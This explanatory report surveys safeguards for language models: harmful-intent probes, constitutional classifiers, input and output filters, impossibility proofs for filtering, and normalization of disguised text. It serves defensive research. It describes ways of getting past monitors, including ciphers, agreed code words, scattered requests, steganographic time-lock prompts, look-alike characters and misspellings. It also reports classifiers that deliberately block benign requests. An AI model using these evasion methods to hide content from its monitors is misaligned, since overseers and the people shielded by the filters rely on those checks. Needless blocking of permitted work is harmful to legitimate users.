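Cunningham and colleagues did not report separate results for each kind of altered text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes on text in five ciphers, which replaced letters, changed their order or turned them into numbers.

The researchers trained a probe on the activations that ordinary text produced in Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained small additions to the model so it could read the ciphers, and attached the same probe without retraining it. They measured how often the probe scored a random harmful exchange higher than a random harmless one (AUROC). Guessing would give 50%.

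| Text | Can the model read it? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Enciphered | No | About 60% |
| Enciphered | Yes, after training | Up to 98.85% |
| Ordinary writing | Yes | 99.90% |

The probe's training data contained no ciphers, but the probe detected harmful content in ciphered text once the model could understand it. A probe could therefore narrow the gap between what the guarded model can write and what its monitor can read, because the probe tends to work on more kinds of text as the model becomes more capable. The probe is nearly useless on a cipher the model cannot read, but the model is also unlikely to give a useful answer in that cipher.

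An AUROC close to 100% does not guarantee good detection at the very low false-positive rates that a provider needs. The experiment covered only ciphers that work on individual characters, so it does not show how well a probe handles agreed substitute words, where the activations may reflect the ordinary meaning, the secret one or both.

He and colleagues also acknowledge that their attackers did not adapt to the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible for an attacker who sees only the answers, but one who knew how the probe worked could look for text that keeps the probe's score low. Tests with a fixed set of ciphers cannot show how hard that would be.

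The same researchers also tried to reduce false alarms on technical vocabulary. A probe that depends on its highest score may flag a harmless biology lesson because of a few alarming terms. They trained theirs on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows of text, so one high score was no longer enough to flag an exchange. For harmless examples, they penalized scores that varied widely across the suspicious parts of the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. It still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where harmless discussion can produce a steady pattern that resembles harmful planning.

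### Classifiers on current Claude models

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, where the boundary between harmful and legitimate use is less clear. Someone may look for a flaw in a program to exploit it or to fix it. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve either attack or defence, and benign uses. Anthropic designs the classifiers to block the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic sets the threshold with a "safety margin" and accepts more false alarms so that fewer harmful requests get through.

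When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the user whenever a safeguard was triggered. This makes a false alarm less disruptive than an outright refusal would be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier system, because a session can contain many exchanges and the newer safeguards cover more subjects.

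NeuralTrust, an AI security company, says the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 use a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues has the same basic arrangement. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Opus 5 match those on Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so Fable 5 probably used the two-stage arrangement too.

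Fable 5 also started with a very broad biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the alternative was to delay the model while researchers refined the classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. It still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm.

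Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of its severity scale. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.2, the newest version, was released in November 2026 and also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organizations that do legitimate work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

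## Why filtering outputs differs from filtering inputs

The first constitutional classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, and later ones checked them together. The two texts pose different problems for a filter because a prompt only has to make sense to the model, while an answer has to give a person content they can use.

| | Input filter | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The user, who controls every character | The model, which the user can only instruct |
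| Who has to understand it | The model | A person, perhaps with the help of software |
| What the filter sees | The request, but not what the model will do with it | The answer, and also the prompt if the monitor is an exchange classifier |
| When it can act | Before the model writes or does anything | While the model writes, or once it has finished |
| Result of missing harm | The model may still refuse, and an output monitor may still stop the answer | The user gets the content |
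| Result of a false alarm | The user gets no answer, although the answer might have been harmless | The user loses an answer that the provider has already paid to produce |

### What the reader has to recover

For an output monitor, the unprotected forms of altered text are those that the model can write and the user can recover but the monitor cannot read, or (*W* ∩ *U*) \ *J*. For prompts, let *R* be the forms the model can read and *J* the forms the input filter can read. The unprotected forms are then *R* \ *J*. *U* is not needed because no person has to read the prompt. A user can therefore disguise a prompt so heavily that no person could read it, as long as the model can still follow it.

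A prompt can lose more detail than an answer and still be understood. A model that receives "whn dos lbrry cls" can guess the question because few others would fit. The answer has to supply a fact the user doesn't know, so the user can't recover it from context. If the alteration leaves the user unsure whether the library closes at five or nine, the answer is useless.

Prompts also offer more room to hide things. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607, so an input filter had about 32 times as much text to read. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a request past the input filter by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. Such attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it reassembled the pieces in ways that resembled a cipher.

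The main disadvantage of an output monitor is that it may check an AI agent's reply after the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. To prevent such actions, a provider has to check the prompt, or check each action before it happens.

### Answers that only the conversation explains

Altered output must still be readable to a person, which helps the defender only if the monitor can read it too. A monitor that sees only the answer cannot interpret agreed substitute words, as in "The bakery sleeps at nine".

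The model has to get the code from somewhere, most obviously from the user's messages. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, since their first output monitor did not receive those messages. The output monitor then had to deal mainly with answers that a reader can interpret without the prompt, such as text in base64.

People invent codes for harmless reasons too, such as word games, spy stories and lessons about ciphers, and an input filter must judge these requests before there is an answer to check. It can also miss a code when the user poses a riddle and leaves the model to work out what the words stand for. An exchange classifier has another chance to catch the code once the answer appears.

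### What each classifier added

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each part of their first system contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from the private red-teaming programme and the same pass mark for answers.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output monitor | 0.5% |

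Out of 1,000 such prompts, the input classifier stopped about 120 of the 140 that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output monitor stopped about 15 of the remaining 20. We cannot conclude from these figures that the input classifier is better, because the researchers did not report testing the output monitor alone, and it might have caught most of the same 120. If they had added it first, its share of the improvement would have looked larger.

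Sharma and colleagues suspect that the starting rate was low because the red teamers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model without safety training gave few answers that counted as harmful. The test used the prototype's classifiers, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% allowed even fewer attacks to succeed, but nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it.

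The automated test on chemical weapons included 5,681 attempts that used methods or alterations absent from the training data. Unexpectedly, the output classifiers performed better on these than on familiar attempts. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the alterations were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced may still have resembled those in the output classifier's training data. Second, the unfamiliar attacks were more likely to impair the model, and its poor answers may have looked more suspicious.

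The first explanation points to a real advantage of checking outputs. Many disguised versions of a question can lead to the same plain answer, and the monitor only has to recognize that answer. The advantage disappears if the prompt also includes an instruction to disguise the answer in an unfamiliar way. The second explanation is less reassuring, because a more capable model may handle the same attack and write an answer that looks normal.

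### Filter positions compared on ordinary text

Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared filter positions directly. They took 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages people sent to a chatbot, and had GPT-5 answer them. The filter was a small classifier that ToxicChat's creators had trained on part of the collection. Language models graded the results. A result counted as "useful" if the user saw a harmless and relevant reply.

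| Filter position | Useful replies, share of all turns | Harmful share of replies shown | Harmful replies shown, share of all turns | Turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.79% | 1.33% | 1.33% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 84.31% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 12.84% |
| Response only | 92.55% | 0.65% | 0.62% | 4.07% |
| Prompt and response | 83.20% | 0.23% | 0.19% | 14.04% |

Of the three filter setups, filtering only the responses kept the most useful replies but let through the most harmful ones. Users would have seen 75 harmful replies without a filter, 35 with the response filter, 16 with the prompt filter and 11 with both. The response filter removed about five useful replies for each harmful one it stopped, while the prompt filter removed 11. Adding the prompt filter to the response filter stopped 24 more harmful replies but removed another 529 useful ones, or 22 for each harmful reply stopped.

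The comparison partly reflects how strict each filter was. The prompt filter blocked three times as many turns as the response filter, so it unsurprisingly let less harm through. A response filter with a lower threshold might have matched the prompt filter's safety while blocking fewer useful replies, but we can't tell from these figures.

The results also depend on the definition of usefulness, which counted a refusal as useful if it addressed the user's request but did not count a standard message from the filter. The prompt filter blocked 110 harmless prompts and the response filter 81, a difference of only 29, but the gap in useful replies was 466. Most of that gap therefore came from prompts graded as toxic, to which GPT-5 had given a harmless and relevant reply, in many cases presumably a refusal. The prompt filter's extra harm to people with harmless requests was much smaller than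 one would infer from the gap between 92.55% and 84.31%.

Hu and colleagues give a plausible reason for the response filter's advantage. A modern model already refuses or safely handles most harmful requests, so a filter on its responses only has to catch what remains. A prompt filter blocks many requests that the model would have handled well.

Their second test set, 1,250 conversations with many harmful prompts written for the test, ranked the three setups in the same order. Usefulness was 85.68% with the response filter, 47.84% with the prompt filter and 45.84% with both. Harmful replies were shown in 2.40%, 1.28% and 0.96% of turns, respectively. The differences are far smaller in ordinary traffic. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production prompts, removing the prompt filter from a system with both reduced wrongly blocked harmless prompts from 0.118% to 0.093% of turns. The harmful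 share of replies shown rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, according to an automatic grader.

False alarms on responses can do less harm if the provider rewrites flagged answers instead of blocking them. In the ToxicChat test, a small language model rewrote the flagged answers and the filter checked each new version. This reduced blocked turns from 230 to 28 and raised usefulness to 95.99%, while the number of harmful replies shown stayed at 35. However, some rewritten answers on subjects close to self-harm left out details of crisis services that were in the originals.

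Rewriting cannot help when the filter misses the original answer. In the second test set, the filter missed 30 of 46 harmful responses, and all 30 reached the user. It could miss more if the answers were altered. Hu and colleagues did not test altered text, and their results may not apply to it, because a disguised request can weaken the model's own refusals while a disguised answer weakens the filter. A provider that relies on response filtering alone would then lose both protections.

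### How much disguise harms the answer

A model may give worse answers when it has to disguise them. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used two attack methods that split up the question and altered the answer. With either method, the meaning of the answer did not depend on the prompt.

| Condition | Correct answers | Advantage over guessing |
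|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | 49.2 points |
| First method | 32.3% | 7.3 points |
| Second method | 49.0% | 24.0 points |

Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The first method removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Part of that loss may have come from splitting up the question rather than from altering the answer. The figures also don't cover agreed substitute words, which could reduce accuracy less because the model writes in normal sentences.

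The difference in loss between the two methods matters more to a defender than the average loss, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the one that degrades the model's answers least. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find other methods that preserve more of the model's ability and still get past the classifiers. A provider therefore cannot rely on poor answers alone as a safeguard.

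The differences grow when a task needs several correct answers. If a user needed five and the questions were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be 22% without disguise, 0.4% with the first method and 2.8% with the second. A person without expertise would also struggle to notice which answers were wrong. The calculation exaggerates the effect, since a real user could ask again or check some answers elsewhere, but it shows why a disguise that reduces accuracy slightly is much more dangerous than one that reduces it a lot.

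Claude Opus 4 is no longer a leading model, and newer models may lose less accuracy. Developers can measure the loss on harmless science questions for each new model and each form of alteration. The forms that preserve the most accuracy deserve the most attention in tests of the monitor.

### Why no filter can be certain about meaning

Some researchers have tried to prove that filtering must fail. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges what an output means. Their proof has four premises:

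1. If a text is forbidden, a reversibly altered version is forbidden too, provided the recipient knows how to reverse the alteration.
2. The model can apply any reversible alteration that the user describes.
3. The user may know how to reverse an alteration that the filter does not know about.
4. The filter sees only the output.

Suppose a rule forbids "The library closes at nine" and permits "The roses need water". Some reversible alteration turns the first sentence into the second. When the filter receives the sentence about roses, it cannot rule out that the model started from the library sentence and that the user knows how to reverse the alteration. By the first premise, it would have to forbid the roses sentence too. The same argument applies to every permitted output, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything. The proof holds even when outputs have a maximum length.

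The argument depends on what might have happened, so it rules out certainty but doesn't establish how often a filter errs. For example, a filter that passes sentences about roses will nearly always be right. The second premise is also idealized. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models make mistakes when they transform text, though a model that can run code could follow such instructions more reliably. The losses on GPQA Diamond suggest how far one real model fell short of the premise.

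The fourth premise does not hold for an exchange classifier, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that combine the prompt and the output. Such a filter would still fail if the user had a decryption key that never appeared in the conversation. The provider could refuse to deliver text that its monitor cannot read, but this would also block some legitimate encrypted data. Glukhov and colleagues did not consider methods that read the model's internal states, such as activation probes.

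They argue that when a prompt contains a program for the model to carry out, an input filter may have no general way to find out the result except by running it, but they offer no matching proof against input filters. A filter of either kind that judges one exchange at a time cannot prevent a user from combining harmless answers from separate conversations into something harmful.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, specify when an exact filter can exist, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a rule against programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, because no algorithm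 can predict the behaviour of every possible program. For an undecidable rule, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. An exact filter therefore exists in principle, even if only as an enormous list of forbidden texts. This is compatible with the proof by Glukhov and colleagues, which covers limited lengths, because Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, while for Glukhov and colleagues a text's status depends on what its recipient can decode.

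Amer and colleagues also stress that infinitely many errors do not imply a high error rate, because the texts involved may almost never occur. A low average error rate can still hide serious losses when attackers choose the texts. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

α · σ · λ

If one in 10,000 uses came from an attacker and 5% of attacks succeeded, a million uses would include about five successful attacks, however well the filter handled everything else.

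### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask what a filter can do when it has less computing power than the model it protects. Their main theorem concerns prompts and assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. The best-known version takes a number *r*, squares it *t* times and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes:

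*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

With *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The assumption is that someone who does not know the primes has to go through all the steps, and that extra processors do not help. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The creator multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, divides the exponent 2^5 = 32 by 20 to get the remainder 12, and finds that 2^12 also leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves no time here, but it saves a great deal when *t* is in the millions.

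In the proof, an ordinary-looking prompt hides an encrypted instruction in the random choices used to produce it, and solving a puzzle unlocks the instruction. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster does not, and it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This is steganography rather than altered text, because no person could read the instruction. The proof relies on a prompt being able to carry a message that only the model understands.

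Other versions of the theorem use different assumptions. A polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Any filter a provider could realistically run is of this kind.

| Text checked | Assumptions | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompt | The attacker and the model share a secret key; one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist | All polynomial-time filters |
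| Prompt | The model has a public key and cooperates with the attacker; public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Response | Time-lock puzzles exist; neither the model nor the filter can check whether the response is harmful | All polynomial-time filters, even those more powerful than the model |

Each theorem proves only that filtering fails for some possible model, not that it fails for every model or for any model now in use. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not make the construction likely to appear in an ordinary language model.

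The result for responses has little bearing on altered text, because it applies only when harm is hard to recognize even in plain words. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. An altered answer to a dangerous question is often easy to judge once its plain text is restored, and a monitor with the same tools and conversation as the user can try to restore it.

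Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit a prompt before passing it on. They show that if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden instruction can survive a filter that makes only those edits. Normalization could therefore remove some disguises from prompts without removing every hidden message.

### Whether new discoveries undermine the proofs

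Faster algorithms cannot affect the results of Glukhov and Amer and their colleagues, because those results do not assume that any calculation is slow. The results of Ball and colleagues do rely on that kind of assumption, so a polynomial-time method for reversing every supposed one-way function would remove the basis for the second and third theorems in the table. An algorithm that was faster than before but still slower than polynomial time would force people to use longer keys, but the theorems would still hold.

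The version of the time-lock puzzles with secret primes relies on the same kind of number as RSA, a widely used encryption method, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. Ball and colleagues point to a newer version based on lattice problems, which researchers hope will resist quantum computers. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal version of Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a theoretical quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack poses no immediate threat to existing cryptography, and rumours that RSA had fallen were false.

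On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed a separate discovery that affects some cryptographic systems now in use but does not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the affected algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it affects puzzles based on secret primes. If it does, the lattice version could still support the theorem.

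A provider would gain little even if both versions failed, because the attacks that got past constitutional classifiers used codes, ciphers and scattered requests, none of which depends on time-lock puzzles.

### What the proofs leave possible

Ball and colleagues' main theorem applies only to prompt filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. An output monitor can still catch a plainly harmful answer after the model has decoded a hidden request. The theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, because they use the results of the computation the model has already done to understand the prompt. The theorem is most relevant to input filters that providers run because they use much less computing power than the model.

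Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling what each user and tool can access and monitoring users over time. A provider could also restrict a model to a list of approved outputs, which would prevent unexpected answers but make the model much less useful.

Amer and colleagues show that perfect enforcement is sometimes possible for AI agents. For example, a monitor can perfectly enforce a rule against sending email outside a company if it sees every action in advance and can block it. For rules about what a text means, they advise providers to state an acceptable error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to.

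## Restoring standard characters and spelling before classification

A provider can make altered text easier to classify by first converting it to a standard form. A program called a normalizer converts a copy of the text, and the monitor reads this copy instead of the original or alongside it. The user still receives the original. One normalizer can serve several monitors, and a developer can add a rule for a new alteration without retraining any of them.

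### One sentence through six steps

The table shows how the steps change a harmless sentence that contains one alteration for each step to undo. The first word uses the wide letters found in East Asian typesetting. In "lib·rаry", the dot stands for a soft hyphen and the "а" is Cyrillic.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | Ｔｈｅ lib·rаry c-l-o-s-e-s at n1ne on Wendesday |
| Unicode normalization | The lib·rаry c-l-o-s-e-s at n1ne on Wendesday |
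| Removal of invisible characters | The librаry c-l-o-s-e-s at n1ne on Wendesday |
| Mapping of confusables | The library c-l-o-s-e-s at n1ne on Wendesday |
| Repair of spacing and punctuation | The library closes at n1ne on Wendesday |
| Reversal of digits used as letters | The library closes at nine on Wendesday |
| Spelling correction | The library closes at nine on Wednesday |

The order of the repairs matters. Hidden characters have to be removed early because one inside a word can prevent every later rule from matching that word. Hyphens have to be removed before the digit rule runs, since that rule needs whole words and would not match "n-1-n-e". Spelling correction comes last because it involves the most guesswork, and each earlier repair reduces the amount needed.

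### Characters with more than one code

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows several ways to write the same text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should look identical, as with "é" written as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalents also represent the same character but may look different, as with "Ｔ" and "T", or "²" and "2".

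Of the four normalization forms, the two with a K in their names also replace compatibility equivalents, and the two that end in C join letters and accents into single characters where possible. The table shows what each form does to "ﬁancé" spelled with the joined character "ﬁ".

| Form | "ﬁ" | "é" | Characters in the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Unchanged | Letter and separate accent | 6 |
| NFC | Unchanged | One character | 5 |
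| NFKD | "f" and "i" | Letter and separate accent | 7 |
| NFKC | "f" and "i" | One character | 6 |

The worked example uses NFKC, which turns the wide letters into ordinary ones. No Unicode normalization form changes unaccented English letters, ordinary digits or common punctuation, so "c-l-o-s-e-s" and "n1ne" stay as they are.

Compatibility normalization also leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because it merges variants of one character, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters are different characters that look alike. Merging lookalike letters would make it harder to convert text to lower case. The capitals B, Β and В look the same in Latin, Greek and Cyrillic, but their lower-case forms are b, β and в. If all three capitals shared a code, a program would have to know the language before it could convert a word to lower case. A technical note on the Unicode Consortium's website adds that traditional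 studies of writing have always treated the three scripts as distinct.

Streaming complicates normalization because two normalized pieces of text may not be normalized once joined. For example, one batch of tokens could end with "e" and the next could start with its accent. A streaming monitor therefore has to normalize the text around each boundary again. It also has to keep the end of the previous batch to repair a word that arrives as "c-l-o" and then "-s-e-s".

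### Invisible characters

Soft hyphens and zero-width spaces have no compatibility equivalent, so NFKC doesn't remove them. Unicode marks them, along with other characters that programs normally don't display, as "default ignorable". The simplest rule is to delete every character with this mark.

Deleting invisible characters can damage text in some languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a six-letter Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner between its fourth and fifth letters, but "names of" without it. In Sinhala, deleting an invisible joiner garbles the first syllable of "Sri Lanka".

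The document recommends allowing these characters only where the script needs them, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. The rule is meant for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, but a normalizer can apply the same idea to ordinary text by keeping joiners in Persian or Sinhala words and deleting them from English ones.

### Look-alikes from other alphabets

For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table of confusables. The blogger paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, puts its size at 6,565 characters. To compare two strings, a program converts each to a "skeleton":

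1. Separate letters from their accents (NFD).
2. Delete default ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with the standard look-alike listed in the table.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. "Paypal" written with Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton as the all-Latin version, so a program can detect the imitation. If the text contains right-to-left writing, the program must put the characters in the order they appear on screen before it computes the skeleton.

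Skeletons are meant for comparison and make poor input for a classifier. The table maps the digit "1" to "l" and the letter "m" to "rn", so "museum" becomes "rnuseurn". It also turns "n1ne" into "nlne", which the digit rule can't repair because the digit is gone. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

Skeletons still work well for finding camouflaged versions of listed words. If a developer converts both the list and the monitored text to skeletons, "librаry" matches "library", and the strange spellings don't matter because they appear in both. The method can produce false matches, though, because if A looks like B and B looks like C, the table treats A and C as confusable even when nobody would mix them up. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo describes a team that dropped the mapping from "m" to "rn"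 to reduce false positives.

For text that a classifier will read, a developer can use a smaller table that replaces foreign look-alikes with Latin letters and leaves Latin letters and digits alone. It is safer to apply it only to words that mix scripts. The Unicode test for this lists the scripts in which each character can occur and checks whether any script is common to them all. The following examples come from the standard:

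| Word | What it contains | Does it mix scripts? | Rule that can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Mathematical letters | No | NFKC |
| Сirсlе | Three Cyrillic letters among Latin ones | Yes | Mapping of confusables |
| Circ1e | The digit "1" | No | Digit reversal |
| СігсӀе | Only Cyrillic letters | No | Mapping of confusables, if the context suggests English |

The mixed-script test misses a word written entirely in Cyrillic. A normalizer could convert the word if the surrounding words are English, but an English text may also quote a real Russian word, which the normalizer might convert by mistake. Japanese normally combines several scripts, so the test treats them as one writing system.

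NFKC normalization and the confusables table sometimes disagree. NFKC turns the long s, "ſ", into "s", while the confusables table turns it into "f", which it resembles. Applying NFKC first gives the right reading of an old printed text. The confusables table can change between versions of Unicode, so a developer who updates it should test the monitor again.

### Spacing, punctuation and digits

Two groups with members at Facebook or its parent company, Meta, built normalizers for social media posts. The program in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) looks for a symbol or space that separates every letter of a word, then removes it and joins the letters. The program in *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) counts the punctuation marks inside each word. It leaves the word alone if there are only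 a few, as in "don't", or if the word looks like a web address. Otherwise, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins neighbouring single letters.

Both rules repair "c-l-o-s-e-s". Spaces are harder to remove correctly because they also separate words. If a writer puts one space between all the letters, even across word boundaries, "i s n o w h e r e" could mean "is nowhere" or "is now here".

Digits can be ambiguous too, since "1" can stand for "i" or "l". A program can try both and keep whichever gives a dictionary word, so "n1ne" becomes "nine". But "fa1l" could be "fail" or "fall", so the program has to use the rest of the sentence to choose. The program should ignore numbers that stand alone, such as the 9 in "closes at 9", and needs a list of exceptions for forms like "1st" and "MP3".

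Some writers replace most of a word's letters with symbols. Bitton and colleagues compiled a list of toxic words that users often censor this way. Their program restores a listed word if the first letter, last letter and length match, whatever the symbols are. If "library" were on the list, the program would change "l#####y" to "library", even if the writer meant "lottery".

### Spelling correction

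A spelling corrector often has many candidates to choose from. Bhalerao and colleagues found 26 entries in a large English word list that are one character away from "like". The corrector therefore needs to use the rest of the sentence to choose the right word.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a corrector to restore spelling before classification. For each word, its input is the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter between them, without their order. It uses the whole sentence to choose each word from a vocabulary of 10,000. For words outside that vocabulary, the researchers tried leaving them unchanged, replacing them with "a", and passing them to a second corrector with a vocabulary of about 78,000.

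The corrector was tested in front of a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. An automated attacker tried changes to the inner letters of a word until one made the classifier choose the wrong label. Without the corrector, these attacks reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Training the classifier on such attacks raised accuracy only to 47.0%, while correcting the spelling helped much more.

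| Treatment of unknown words | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy, normal text | Accuracy, one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% |
| Use the second corrector | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% |

Sensitivity is the number of different outputs that a set of altered versions produces, divided by the number of versions. If ten misspellings lead to three different outputs, sensitivity is 30%. Replacing unknown words with "a" left more words wrong than using the second corrector, but it protected the classifier better because the attacker had fewer outputs to choose from.

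That option would be risky for an output monitor, which may depend on rare technical words. In a monitor for gardening advice, "The rhododendron needs water" might become "The a needs water". When the researchers' task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, accuracy on normal text fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the corrector changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged avoided this loss and still raised accuracy against two-letter attacks from 31.0% to 81.5%. This second test used only 200 examples.

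### Why stability and fidelity conflict

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this trade-off. An encoding α converts each text *x* into a code, and the classifier receives only the code. Let *B*(*x*) be the set of altered versions of *x* that the defender wants to handle.

- The encoding is stable if α(*x*′) = α(*x*) for every *x*′ in *B*(*x*). No alteration in the set can then change the classifier's verdict.
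- It is faithful if different original texts keep different codes, so that the classifier can still distinguish them.

Suppose an alteration can add or remove one letter inside a word. Adding a letter to "at" gives "aut", and so does removing one from "aunt". Stability requires "aut" to have the same code as both "at" and "aunt". The two real words must then share a code, so the encoding is not faithful. No program that looks at one word at a time can avoid this, because "aut" alone does not show which word it came from.

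Giving every text the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, while keeping every spelling distinct would offer no protection. Jones and colleagues look for a compromise by sorting words into groups that share a code. For each word *w*, let ρ(*w*) be its frequency and *n*(*w*) the number of different codes that its altered versions receive. Let *v*(*w*) be a list of numbers with a 1 in the position for that word and 0 everywhere else, and let μ(*w*) be the average of these lists for all the words in its group, weighted by frequency. Then

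Stability = −Σ ρ(*w*) · *n*(*w*)

Fidelity = −Σ ρ(*w*) · ‖*v*(*w*) − μ(*w*)‖²

and the program looks for groups that give the highest value of γ · Fidelity + (1 − γ) · Stability. The setting γ controls how much weight fidelity receives.

In a hypothetical language with only two words, "at" makes up 90% of the text and "aunt" makes up 10%. If each word has its own code, the misspelling "aut" gets the code for "at" because "at" is more common.

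| | Separate codes | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | −1.10 | −1.00 |
| Fidelity | 0 | −0.18 |
| Combined score, γ = 0.3 | −0.770 | −0.754 |
| Combined score, γ = 0.5 | −0.550 | −0.590 |

At γ = 0.3, the shared code scores slightly higher, so the program merges the words. At γ = 0.5, it keeps them separate.

Jones and colleagues applied the method to 100,000 common words with γ = 0.3 and replaced each word with the most common member of its group. Their attacker could make one change inside every word. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million altered versions under this rule, but these versions produce so few codes that the researchers could check every possible result. The researchers averaged accuracy over six general language tasks, none of which concerned harmful content.

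| System | Accuracy, normal text | Accuracy, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with a spelling corrector from Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with grouped words | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly in every altered version. The figures for the other two systems come from a limited search for damaging alterations, so a more thorough attacker could lower them. The protection lowered accuracy on normal text by about ten percentage points.

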